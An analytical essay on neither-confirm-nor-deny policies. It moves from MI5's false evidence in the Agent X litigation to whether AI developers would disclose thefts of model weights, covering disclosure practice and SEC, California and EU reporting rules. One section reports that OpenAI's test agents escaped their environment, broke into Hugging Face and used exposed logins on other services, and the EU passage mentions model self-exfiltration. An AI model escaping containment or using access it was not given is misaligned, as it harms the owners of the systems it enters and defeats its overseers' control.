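An internal investigation and an outside review by Sir Jonathan Jones, formerly the government's most senior lawyer, then concluded that nobody had deliberately misled the court. Neither had asked De Simone about the calls. In May 2025 he produced more notes and recordings, which showed how many calls there had been and that Officer 2 had discussed the five other people. Both inquiries considered the new evidence, but only after reaching their conclusions. In July, Carr and colleagues decided they could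 not rely on either inquiry and called for a new investigation.

MI5 kept refusing to confirm or deny that X was an agent until 23 May 2025. Three weeks earlier, the government's barrister had told the court there was "no real dispute" that De Simone's notes and transcript were genuine. The judges called MI5's position "patently unrealistic" and pointed out that it cast formal doubt on a truthful witness. They also thought it would have done nothing to reassure other agents.

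The injunction against naming X already protected him without the refusal, and the BBC did not ask the court to lift it. The public could learn that X had been an agent without learning who he was, just as the undercover policing inquiry could discuss officers by number.

### MI5's written exceptions

By the time Singh gave judgment on 30 July 2025, it had emerged that MI5 had at least two written policies, and possibly three, that allowed it to depart from NCND. Its media policy allowed this when a journalist was planning a story that would damage national security. Officers first had to consult operational colleagues and lawyers, and get express authority from the director general or a deputy. They also had to record what they disclosed, to whom, why and on whose authority. In very exceptional cases, MI5 could make a public statement, normally after clearing it with ministers.

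MI5 had shown the tribunal none of these policies. Singh found this "both surprising and disappointing", and observed that far more people at MI5 must have known about the policies than about the calls. The tribunal had accepted that weighing each case would undermine the guarantee to agents, even though MI5's own policies required officers to weigh each case.

The exceptions were defensible. Telling one journalist in confidence does not change what the public can infer from later refusals, if he keeps the secret. X had consented to the disclosure, according to questions that the tribunal's counsel drafted for investigators, so MI5 may not have broken its promise to him. But Beth's lawyers had asked the tribunal to draw the same distinction between telling someone privately and telling the public. If the tribunal had seen the policies, it could still have ruled against her, but it would have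 had to explain why MI5 could tell a journalist about X but not Beth, who was suing over his abuse. The tribunal set aside its 2024 decision.

### The Goldring investigation

The prime minister ordered a new investigation in September 2025, led by Sir John Goldring, IPCO's deputy commissioner. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarises his findings of "serious and systemic failures". The officer who made the disclosure knew throughout what he had done but did not report it. Others at MI5 also knew, yet the false account persisted. X's file contained evidence that should have led MI5 to investigate further. Lawyers assumed that everyone contributing to the witness statements understood their duty to be candid with the court, and did not explain it.

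Goldring also found that MI5 had never obtained proper authorisation for the departure from policy, although the High Court had described Officer 2 as authorised. This may help explain what had puzzled Jones, who could not see what anyone would gain by lying about a disclosure MI5 had approved. An officer who admitted to the calls might have had to explain who had approved them and what he had said about the other five people.

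According to the report, as described in IBTimes UK's *Why Is MI5 Being Accused of Lying to the Courts?*, Officer 2 told his successor, Officer 3, that he "thought he had not" confirmed X's role. Witness A's statement to the court contained no such doubt. Goldring found that when the team that handled X tried to point out that there had been a departure from policy, Officer 3 "effectively shut down" their attempts. MI6 (Britain's foreign intelligence service) and a foreign intelligence agency had been told the truth, but three British courts had not.

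### The decision against contempt proceedings

MI5 (2026) announced in March that it had settled Beth's claim without admitting liability, and it paid her compensation. JNS's *Britain’s MI5 security agency admits officers gave false evidence* reports that MI5's barrister told the High Court in September that the agency accepted Goldring's findings "without reservation". The court was deciding whether to begin contempt proceedings, which can lead to a fine or up to two years in prison. According to LBC's *Britain’s top spy chief should face contempt proceedings*, Beth's barrister, Charlotte Kilroy, argued that the false evidence did not come from a single "bad apple" and that MI5 had benefited from it. MI5 argued that proceedings were unnecessary, partly because Officer 2 had already lost his good reputation among colleagues.

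On 3 November 2026, the court decided that it would not be in the public interest to pursue contempt proceedings against any officer, the director general or MI5 itself. One reason was the enormous complexity of such proceedings, according to ABC Color's *La Justicia británica exime al MI5 de un proceso de desacato* (2026). The judges left open a criminal case if police find enough evidence to pass to prosecutors, according to The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026).

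*Spies and judges*, a critical column by Green in Prospect magazine, describes several other reasons the judges gave. They said that a fine would divert money from fighting terrorism, that they were not well placed to test the evidence, and that MI5 appeared to have no legal identity of its own. Green replies that courts regularly fine water companies even though the money could have been spent on preventing pollution, that testing evidence is a court's job, and that chief constables already answer in law for their police forces.

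He gives more weight to the judges' point that they could not simply adopt Goldring's findings, because some of them were disputed. MI5 had accepted the findings, so the dispute presumably came from individual officers. Anyone facing prison should be able to contest the evidence in court, so the judges were right not to punish people based on Goldring's report alone. That is a weaker reason for not holding a hearing at all. Green doubts that prosecutors will bring a case, because they must apply their own public interest test and the court has already expressed a view.

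### Could this happen elsewhere?

Some of what went wrong was particular to MI5. Judges normally give great weight to its national security assessments, and closed hearings kept its account from the one outsider who could contradict it. Oversight also depends heavily on MI5 reporting its own errors, as Caroline Wilson Palow of the campaign group Privacy International says in KIOS's *U.K. High Court slams MI5 over informant deception and lack of transparency* (2025). A company has fewer of these advantages. Unlike MI5, it has a legal identity, so a court could fine it without having to decide whom to name. Officer 2 also chose to lie, and a different head of communications might have admitted to the calls when colleagues first asked.

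But any organisation can get into trouble by claiming that it never departs from its policy. "We have never confirmed or denied" is a factual claim that a single phone call can make false, whereas "We neither confirm nor deny" can't be a lie because it makes no claim about the incident. After such a call, the organisation has to hide both the call, which the other person may have recorded, and the original secret.

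Organisations are most tempted to make that call when the secret matters most. Suppose an AI developer discovers that intruders are copying its model weights, and a reporter has heard about it. The developer might reasonably tell her the truth and ask her not to publish until it has locked the intruders out. If its press office later tells a customer that the company never discusses security incidents with anyone, the reporter will know that this is false, though the press office may not if nobody told it about the call.

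An organisation therefore needs a record of its departures from its policy to know whether its own claims are true. The record is also a risk, because it confirms the secret in writing and someone may leak it or a court may demand it. Staff will be tempted not to write anything down, particularly if they have exceeded their authority. But without a record, the organisation has to rely on the memories of the staff involved, who have the most reason to forget what they did.

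Following Carr and colleagues' guidance on evidence would have exposed the weakness in MI5's claim. Under that guidance, someone giving evidence on behalf of an organisation should state who supplied the information, how confident that person was, and whether anyone tested it. The person who supplied it should also read and confirm the relevant passage. Witness A would have had to disclose that the statement rested on Officer 2's memory of conversations 19 months earlier. A company could require the same steps before assuring a court or a customer that it had kept to its policy.

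A developer could also admit in advance that it makes exceptions. It might say that it refuses all public comment on weight theft but may inform certain people in confidence, with a named executive's approval. This would sound less impressive than "never", and reporters might threaten to publish to get a private briefing. The developer could reduce that risk by refusing to make exceptions for the press, but then it couldn't stop a story the way MI5 did in 2020.

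## What have AI developers said when their systems were breached?

AI developers have usually answered questions about break-ins, at least in part. None of the companies in the cases below cited a policy of neither confirming nor denying incidents, and some volunteered that intruders had not reached their model weights. Those answers will affect how people interpret any later refusal to comment.

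As of November 2026, there seems to be no public report, confirmed or not, that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model (one that people can use but not download). Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026), an opinionated account of three security failures at OpenAI and Anthropic since July, notes that none of them touched a model.

This is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Suppose each theft had a one-in-five chance of becoming public. Three thefts would all stay hidden 51% of the time, and ten thefts 11% of the time. On that assumption, a long series of thefts is unlikely, but one or two could easily have gone unreported. The chance may be lower than one in five if the thief keeps the copy private, especially if the developer never notices the theft.

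### Weights that did get out

The best-known leaks involved models that developers had already given to outsiders. In February 2023, Meta began sharing the weights of its language model LLaMA with researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta told reporters that some people had tried to get round its approval process, and it defended how it had released the model. Meta did not quite admit the leak, but its statement hid nothing, because anyone could download the files and run them.

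Mistral, a French developer, was more direct. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model to Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, and others noticed that its answers resembled those of a Mistral model that nobody could download. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an old model. Outsiders had already worked out much of this, and confirming it let Mensch add that the model was old. In Jung and Kwon's theory, managers likewise disclose information when investors hear bad news from someone else.

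On 6 October 2026, Fireworks AI, an American company that trains and runs models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It published a notice three days later. At that point, it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or data sets, according to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). On 9 November, Fireworks updated the notice and confirmed that intruders had reached some customers' data sets and incomplete model weights.

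The first notice may have been accurate when Fireworks published it. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes a second break-in on 23 and 24 October, when intruders got into Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider. But *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, UNN's summary of a Bloomberg story, links the partly built models to the investigation of the first break-in. If that is right, Fireworks had missed something in October. Either way, customers reassured by the first notice had to reconsider a month later.

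Fireworks could not have kept the breach quiet for long, because its customers had customers of their own. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the software company Notion heard about the incident on 2 November. Four days later, Fireworks warned Notion that intruders might have reached data belonging to Notion's customers. Notion cut its connection to Fireworks and published a notice that named the company. If Fireworks had refused to comment, readers would still have had Notion's account of what happened.

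### Break-ins that reached other secrets

In early 2023, an outsider got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its technology. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, when the New York Times reported it. According to the newspaper's sources, executives had said nothing publicly because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed that the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the breach a threat to national security and did not tell the FBI.

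For the same reasons, OpenAI might have said nothing if a lone hacker had copied its weights and left customer data alone. Outsiders could therefore learn very little from its silence in 2023 about whether its weights had been copied.

OpenAI has since said more. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a November 2026 Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, reports that the 2023 intruder took details about the GPT-4 model. OpenAI replied that the intruder had reached only the Slack channels (workplace chat rooms) open to the whole company, which implicitly rules out access to the model weights.

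The same story discusses a more recent break-in, in which three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's main code repository in July 2026 and reported the weaknesses to the company. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* dates the access to 25 July and Hacktron's public announcement to 18 September. OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of the report and paid a $6,500 reward. It later told Reuters that the repository does not contain its model weights.

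Anthropic said more when it faced similar questions. The start-up Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, through business software from outside suppliers. Inc. Russia reports that Cathedral told Anthropic about the weaknesses in early October, under a programme that rewards people who find them. The Washington Post published the story on 26 October. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The company said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's source code or its model weights.

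Anthropic had good reason to answer. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the American government, so an alarming report also advertises its services, as Infobae points out. An unnamed senior official had told the Post that if a new company could get in, Chinese hackers would probably have little difficulty. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, an argument it could hardly have made while refusing to say whether the weights were safe.

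Some incidents let outsiders use a model without giving them a copy. In March 2025, the security company GitGuardian warned an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that he had accidentally published a digital key. The key let anyone who found it send questions to at least 60 private or specially adapted models, though this would not normally reveal their weights. It still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian alerted xAI's security team. The online folder containing the key disappeared a few hours later, which suggested that somebody at xAI had read the message. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that xAI did not respond to a request for comment, but by then GitGuardian had established most of the facts.

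In April 2026, unauthorised people were reported to have gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. Anthropic replied that it was investigating the report. Even if entirely correct, the report would show only that people had used the model, not that they had taken its weights.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of 2026 is unusual because the intruder was another developer's software. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face over the weekend of the 11th. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had reached some internal data sets and credentials, but did not say whose system it was.

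In a statement on 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity internally, and that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped it by the time the two companies made contact. James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relays a report that the agents had been active on the open internet for several days. Hugging Face's chief executive nevertheless praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

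After OpenAI's admission, other AI executives pressed the company for details, Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was continuing. Combs (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI also declined to comment. Nobody could infer much from that, since the FBI routinely declines to discuss investigations. Brockman's silence attracted more attention because OpenAI had already disclosed part of what happened.

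By 29 July, OpenAI had disclosed that the agents had also used exposed logins to enter four accounts on other services. It would not name the services publicly but promised to notify their owners, according to Fortune (2026). Notification would give the affected companies the information they needed, but withholding their names did not keep all of them secret. Modal, which runs other companies' code on its computers, confirmed that the agents had used a weakness in a customer's setup.

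Hugging Face then edited its original post to make clear that nobody had hacked Modal itself. This was fair to Modal, but a company with a strict no-comment policy could not have corrected the mistake.

### Who broke the news?

The table sets out who spoke first in the cases where the dates are reasonably clear.

| Incident | When the company knew | When the public learned | Who spoke first | What the company told the public |
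|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of Meta's LLaMA | March 2023 | March 2023 | An anonymous poster | Some people had tried to get round its approval process |
| Break-in at OpenAI | By April 2023 | July 2024 | The New York Times | The intruder reached only company-wide chat channels |
| Leak of a Mistral model | January 2024 | January 2024 | An anonymous uploader | A customer's employee had leaked an old model |
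| Exposed xAI key | 2 March 2025 (one employee), 30 April (security team) | About 1 May 2025 | An outside researcher | No reply |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Mid-July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face | "No evidence of tampering" with public models |
| Hacktron's access to OpenAI | Late July 2026 | 18 September 2026 | Hacktron | It thanked the researchers and had reduced the risk |
| First Fireworks break-in | 6 October 2026 | 9 October 2026 | Fireworks | It had detected no access to customers' models |
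| Cathedral's access to Anthropic | By early October 2026 | 26 October 2026 | The Washington Post | Cathedral did not reach code or weights |
| Second Fireworks break-in | 24 October 2026 | 9 November 2026 | Fireworks | Intruders reached some incomplete weights |

Outsiders broke the news in six of the nine cases. In those cases, the companies were choosing how to respond to a story that already existed, and could not have prevented it by refusing to comment. The table can't include incidents that nobody revealed, so it probably understates how often developers successfully keep quiet. OpenAI kept the 2023 break-in quiet for at least 15 months.

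Hacktron and Cathedral wanted credit for their work, and the people who posted the LLaMA and Mistral files wanted others to have them. Developers would worry most about a foreign intelligence service copying a model's weights, and it would have neither reason to reveal the theft.

Employees are a less predictable source. Five people familiar with OpenAI's security practices described its weaknesses to Reuters, including how much of the company's work was visible to anyone with access to its code. Their willingness to discuss lax controls suggests that some of their colleagues might also disclose a theft.

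Prosecutors can also take the decision to disclose away from the company. A developer that helps prosecute a thief has to expect the theft to appear in court documents. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives.

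### What the wording leaves open

Companies that answer rarely answer the whole question. The value of a statement like "We have found no evidence" depends on how far the investigation has got. Hugging Face used it while it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It also limited the claim to tampering with public models, so the statement would still be true if the intruder had read a private model without changing it.

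OpenAI said it had "not identified any other activity" by its agents as severe or as large in scale as the attack on Hugging Face. This did not rule out incidents it had not found, or smaller ones it had, including those involving the four accounts on other services. A hurried reader could easily have taken the sentence to mean that nothing else had happened.

Other statements cover only one specific place. OpenAI says that its main code repository contains no model weights, which is a good reason to think that Hacktron's researchers didn't find any there, but it doesn't say whether anyone has reached the place where the weights are stored. Modal similarly said that its platform was "not compromised in any way" (Fortune, 2026), although the agents had run code on its computers through a customer's unprotected connection. Both facts are true because the fault lay with the customer.

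The phrase "not a security breach" describes how an incident happened, but people tend to hear it as a description of the damage. Mistral's model leaked without anyone breaking into the company's systems, because a customer's employee already had a copy. Mistral could have truthfully denied a breach of its systems while anyone could download the model's weights.

"We are investigating a report" reveals less than any of these, at least on the first day. A company whose weights are safe may need time to establish that, so it can truthfully give the same reply as a company whose weights were stolen. The reply becomes more revealing as time passes. Suppose a break-in carries a 5% chance that the intruders took the weights. Suppose also that half of the companies whose weights are safe can establish this within a week, and nine in ten within a month, and that they announce it as soon as they can.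 All the other companies say they are still investigating. The chance that such a company's weights were stolen is then 9.5% after a week and 34.5% after a month. A developer could avoid this only by never announcing the result of such an investigation, whatever the outcome.

Anthropic's statement about Cathedral was much more definite. The company reportedly said that Cathedral had not reached the weights, rather than that it had no evidence of this. The claim is plausible because weights are large and a company can watch them closely. Anthropic said that its monitoring had caught "some of" Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and complained that Cathedral had not disclosed everything it did. Anthropic must therefore have relied on its own evidence to rule out access to the weights. It has not published that evidence, so outsiders have to trust its records.

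Anthropic used vaguer language with investors that same month. It warned in its IPO filing that hackers could gain access to proprietary data, including information about its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The word "could" doesn't reveal whether this has already happened. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi complains that such filings are mostly repetitive boilerplate. Boilerplate is well suited to hiding an incident because it reads the same every year. However, the law may not allow a company to describe a theft it knows about as something that "could" happen.

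### When the developer is the accuser

Developers are much more willing to talk when another company copies their model by training its own on the model's outputs. This technique, called distillation, doesn't require access to the weights. Many developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but their terms of service generally forbid competitors from distilling them.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of using a combined total of more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a congressional committee the same month. By September, American government agencies were making similar accusations against six Chinese companies,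 according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026).

No developer has discussed a break-in at its own offices as readily as developers have accused others of distillation. An accusation of distillation presents the developer as a victim of cheating, whereas disclosing a break-in leads people to ask why it was so easy. The developers who reported distillation also wanted something from their audience. Anthropic called for coordinated action by companies and policymakers, which would have been difficult to request without describing the problem.

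Publicity also reveals less in these cases because the copiers already know from their banned accounts that the developer has caught them. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting. An announcement about stolen weights, however, could alert a thief who thought nobody had noticed.

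Even so, developers don't confirm every such campaign. OpenAI announced on 30 September that it had disrupted one that began in July and attributed a core group of accounts to people linked to Moonshot. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation. A few weeks later, the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had not publicly confirmed this when IBTimes UK wrote about it. The earlier announcement had come about two months after the campaign began, so OpenAI may have been silent only because it was still investigating.

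A developer could keep making these accusations and still refuse to discuss its weights, as long as it announced beforehand that it would treat the two subjects differently, because they are easy to tell apart.

Accusations of distillation may make the theft of a model's weights easier to hide. If a rival's model suddenly began to answer like Claude, most people would now suspect distillation before theft, although similar answers don't prove either. A developer that knew its weights had been stolen could let the public assume distillation, but it would be misleading people if it encouraged that assumption.

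### Would a refusal now give a theft away?

If an AI developer refused to confirm or deny a breach, the refusal would probably raise suspicion considerably, but the record of past responses is too short to treat it as a confession. How much suspicion it raises depends on how the developer has answered before.

Suppose an observer starts with no idea of a developer's habits and considers every rate of refusal, from never to always, equally likely. After n honest denials and no refusals, the chance that the developer would refuse next time, despite having nothing to hide, is 1/(n + 2). Suppose also that the prior probability of a theft is 5%, and that a developer with a theft always refuses. The result depends on how many denials the observer has heard:

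| Earlier denials | Chance that a developer without a theft refuses | Probability of theft after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 33% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 38.7% |

Anthropic's statement about Cathedral counts as one clear denial, so an observer who knew nothing else about the company would put the chance of a theft at about 14% if it then refused to comment. OpenAI's position is harder to classify, because it has named places where its weights are not kept and places an intruder did not reach. If observers also judge developers by one another's behaviour, each company's reassurances make it harder for the others to refuse. Observers would have the least reason to be surprised by silence from xAI, which ignored a reporter's question in 2025.

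A refusal to comment is weaker evidence of a theft if developers sometimes confess. If they admitted half of all thefts, only half of the developers with a theft would refuse, and a refusal after three earlier denials would raise the probability of a theft to 11.6% instead of 20.8%. OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face and the Fireworks update don't show what a developer would do if only it and the thief knew, because Hugging Face was already investigating the attack and Fireworks had customers to warn. Observers should probably assume that a developer would keep quiet in that situation.

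These figures don't vary with the circumstances of the question, but in practice a developer would face it just after a publicly known break-in, when the prior would be higher than usual. People would also have Anthropic's reply to Cathedral as a model of how an innocent company responds. Anthropic confirmed the break-in, listed the systems involved and then listed what was safe. If the next developer gives a similar list but leaves out the weights, reporters will notice the omission first.

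The pattern of break-ins makes this worse. Infobae describes an AI laboratory as two companies, one that guards its models closely and another that pays salaries and arranges meetings with the same software as a shoe factory. Intruders have mostly got into the second. As long as that continues, developers will often be able to issue another truthful denial about their weights, and they will want to because the rest of the news is embarrassing.

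To keep the option of refusing to comment, Anthropic would have had to announce the policy before October 2026 and follow it when the Post called. It could have confirmed that Cathedral had reached its sales and personnel systems, but it would have had to decline to say whether the weights were safe, even though it believed they were. It would have had to refuse in the month it filed to sell shares, while a company that had just broken in was publicising how easy it had been.

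## When does the law forbid silence?

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company therefore became subject to an American rule that requires listed companies to announce serious security incidents. If Anthropic now discovered that someone had copied the weights of its best model, it would probably have to say so publicly within days, whatever its policy on answering questions. The rule doesn't apply to OpenAI because it is still private.

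Laws on security incidents may require a company to tell the public, require it to tell a regulator in confidence, or only forbid it to mislead people when it speaks. A company that must tell the public can't maintain an NCND policy for the incidents that duty covers. Under the other two kinds of law, a company can still refuse to answer the public's questions, but one that is forbidden to mislead must make sure that its brochures, share prospectuses and other publications don't do so.

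### Telling investors

Anthropic must now follow Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form on which American listed companies publish news that can't wait for their next financial report. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the rule in July 2023. Once a company determines that an incident is material, it has four business days to describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business, as Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains.

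An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same test to Basic's merger talks in 1988. The test sets no minimum sum, and the cost of training a model is a poor guide to whether its theft is material. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's value at about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, and the nearly $200 million that RAND cited for training Gemini Ultra is about 0.02% of that. Investors would care more about whether a rival could use a stolen copy to win Anthropic's customers. A loss of even 1% of the company's value would be $11 billion. The theft of Anthropic's newest model would very probably be material. The theft of a model it had already retired might not be, in which case Item 1.05 would let Anthropic stay silent.

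The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, which may be well after it discovers the incident. The SEC expects the company to decide without unreasonable delay, but investigators can take weeks to establish what intruders copied. Until it decides, the company can lawfully refuse to comment.

The US Attorney General can also postpone the announcement by telling the SEC in writing that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first postponement can last up to 30 days, and a second can add up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a third can add up to 60 more on national security grounds. To delay beyond those 120 days, the company needs an order from the SEC.

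AT&T obtained two such delays. It learned on 19 April 2024 that a hacker claimed to have copied its customers' call records. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and AT&T announced the theft on 12 July, 84 days after it heard the claim. A foreign state's theft of a leading AI model would seem at least as good a reason for delay. But a developer can't base its policy on getting a delay, because the government decides whether to grant one.

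In the filing, a company can leave out technical details that would hamper its response, and it doesn't have to say who was responsible. A developer could therefore confirm a theft and still neither confirm nor deny that a particular government was behind it. But if required information was missing at first, the company must add it within four business days of it becoming available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC cybersecurity disclosure trends* (2025). River Financial, an American bank group, filed a report on 25 June 2026 and then amended it three times, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a company that sells data on SEC filings.

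Nasdaq requires listed companies to publish material news promptly except in unusual circumstances. This rule conflicts with a strict refusal to comment, as do the New York Stock Exchange's instructions on rumours.

Most large American developers are now subject to these rules or belong to companies that are. Google's parent, Meta and Microsoft have been listed for years, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI ruled out a listing in 2026 (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026), but its president, Greg Brockman, expects it to be ready for one in 2027 (La Región, *La creadora de ChatGPT prevé salir a Bolsa en 2027*, 2026).

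By then the rule may have changed. A *Joint Petition for Rulemaking* on the SEC's website asks the agency to abolish Item 1.05, and SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026), from a group of financial trade associations, repeated the request in April 2026. The associations argue that older rules deal with material incidents well enough, through companies' regular reports and Item 8.01, a general heading for "other events". The request has a sympathetic audience at the SEC, where two commissioners opposed the rule in 2023 and Republican appointees have since become the majority, according to LexBlog. But Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* still listed the four-day duty as in effect in September 2026.

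Abolition would give listed companies back much of their freedom to stay silent. A developer could wait at least until its next regular report. That wait may get longer, because in May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes that proposal and casts doubt on whether all of the SEC's current reforms will survive a change of president. A company that hid a theft under lenient rules could still be hiding it if stricter rules returned.

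### What silence means when a company has to speak

A duty to disclose changes what people can infer from silence, even at companies with nothing to disclose. Suppose 50 of 1,000 listed companies know of a theft they have to report, and 90% of those 50 obey the law. Forty-five file reports. The other five stay silent, as do the 950 with nothing to report. The chance that a silent company is hiding a reportable theft is 5/955, or about 0.5%. If no law required disclosure and every company kept quiet, the chance would be 5%.

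In general, if p is the chance that a company knows of a reportable theft and c is the share of such companies that comply, then:

P(theft | silence) = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

If p is 5%, silence lowers the probability of an incident to 2.6% when half of companies comply with the duty to disclose, and to 0.05% when 99% do. Nobody knows the real compliance rate for stolen weights. Companies lower it when they decide too readily that a theft is immaterial, even if they don't think they are breaking the law.

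The duty also makes it safer for a company that has had no theft to refuse to answer a question. In the earlier example, one in ten companies without a theft refused to comment, and a refusal raised the probability of a theft from 5% to 34.5%. If 90% of companies obey the duty, 45 of the 50 companies with a theft have already announced it. The refusals then come from the other five and from 95 companies without a theft, so the probability after a refusal is 5%, the same as before anyone asked. The duty undoes some of the harm done by companies that deny rumours whenever they can.

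But the protection goes mainly to companies with no theft to hide. A listed developer would have to write the duty into its policy, which might read, "We neither confirm nor deny thefts of model weights, except where the law requires us to announce them." Anyone who trusts the company can then infer from each refusal that it knows of no theft it should already have announced.

That inference holds only for thefts that a company has noticed and considers material, because the duty covers no others. Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies have had a theft, half of them have noticed it, and four in five of those thefts are material. If 18 of the 20 companies with a reportable theft disclose it, the other 982 companies are silent, and 32 of them have had a theft. Silence therefore lowers the probability that a company has had a theft only from 5% to 3.3%. It is also weak evidence about the past few weeks,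 since a company may still be investigating or may have permission to delay.

The thief learns much more. Suppose that thieves have copied important weights from 100 listed developers, and half of the developers have noticed. Once the deadlines have passed, 45 developers have filed reports, so the thieves who stole from them know that they were noticed. Only five of the 55 silent developers have noticed a theft, so each of their thieves can put the chance of having been noticed at 9%, down from 50%. If no developer ever announced a theft, silence would leave that chance at 50%. The rule therefore removes the uncertainty that an NCND policy tries to create for thieves, and a delay from the Attorney General preserves that uncertainty only for a while.

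Voluntary announcements reveal even more. Upbound Group, an American company that leases furniture and electronics, used Item 8.01 in 2026 to report incidents it considered immaterial and promised to reassess them if the facts changed, as *Cybersecurity Incidents* describes. Companies sometimes do this when news of an incident is already circulating. If a developer regularly reports minor thefts this way, outsiders can infer from its silence that it has not had even a minor one. A developer that wants to keep refusing to confirm or deny incidents should announce only what the law requires, so that outsiders could have predicted its choice from the rule alone.

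Item 1.05 also reverses the pattern in Dye's theory, because it requires companies to disclose large attacks and lets them stay silent about small ones.

### Telling a regulator in confidence

California was the first American state to make AI developers report safety incidents, through SB 53, which its governor signed on 29 September 2025. A developer of a frontier model (one trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power) has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the law's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

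The law requires developers to report a theft of model weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury", as a California State Assembly analysis put it shortly before the bill passed. The final law kept that condition. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophe caused by a model, but the law's definition of property damage excludes a fall in the value of shares. If a spy copied the weights of the world's best model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft to California, even if it lost billions in market value.

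The injury may also come long after the theft, in an attack that the developer never connects with its model. The 15 days to report start only when the developer discovers the incident, so it has no duty to report if the thief uses the copy discreetly enough to avoid discovery.

California exempts the reports from its public records law. The state may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. From 2027 it will publish an annual summary without names. Anonymity offers limited protection in such a small industry. Suppose a summary reports exactly one theft, and ten developers are equally likely to have been the victim. The chance that it was any particular developer rises to 10%. If nine truthfully deny it, everyone knows it was the tenth. The law requires officials to leave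 out information that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity, so they may need to omit the theft altogether.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report an incident to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have covered weight thefts that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the Act much closer to California's law, so it probably doesn't cover a theft with no known victims either.

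European rules come closest to covering the theft of model weights. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and does not name stolen weights. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. This includes "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights, which covers a model that copies itself as well as theft by someone else.

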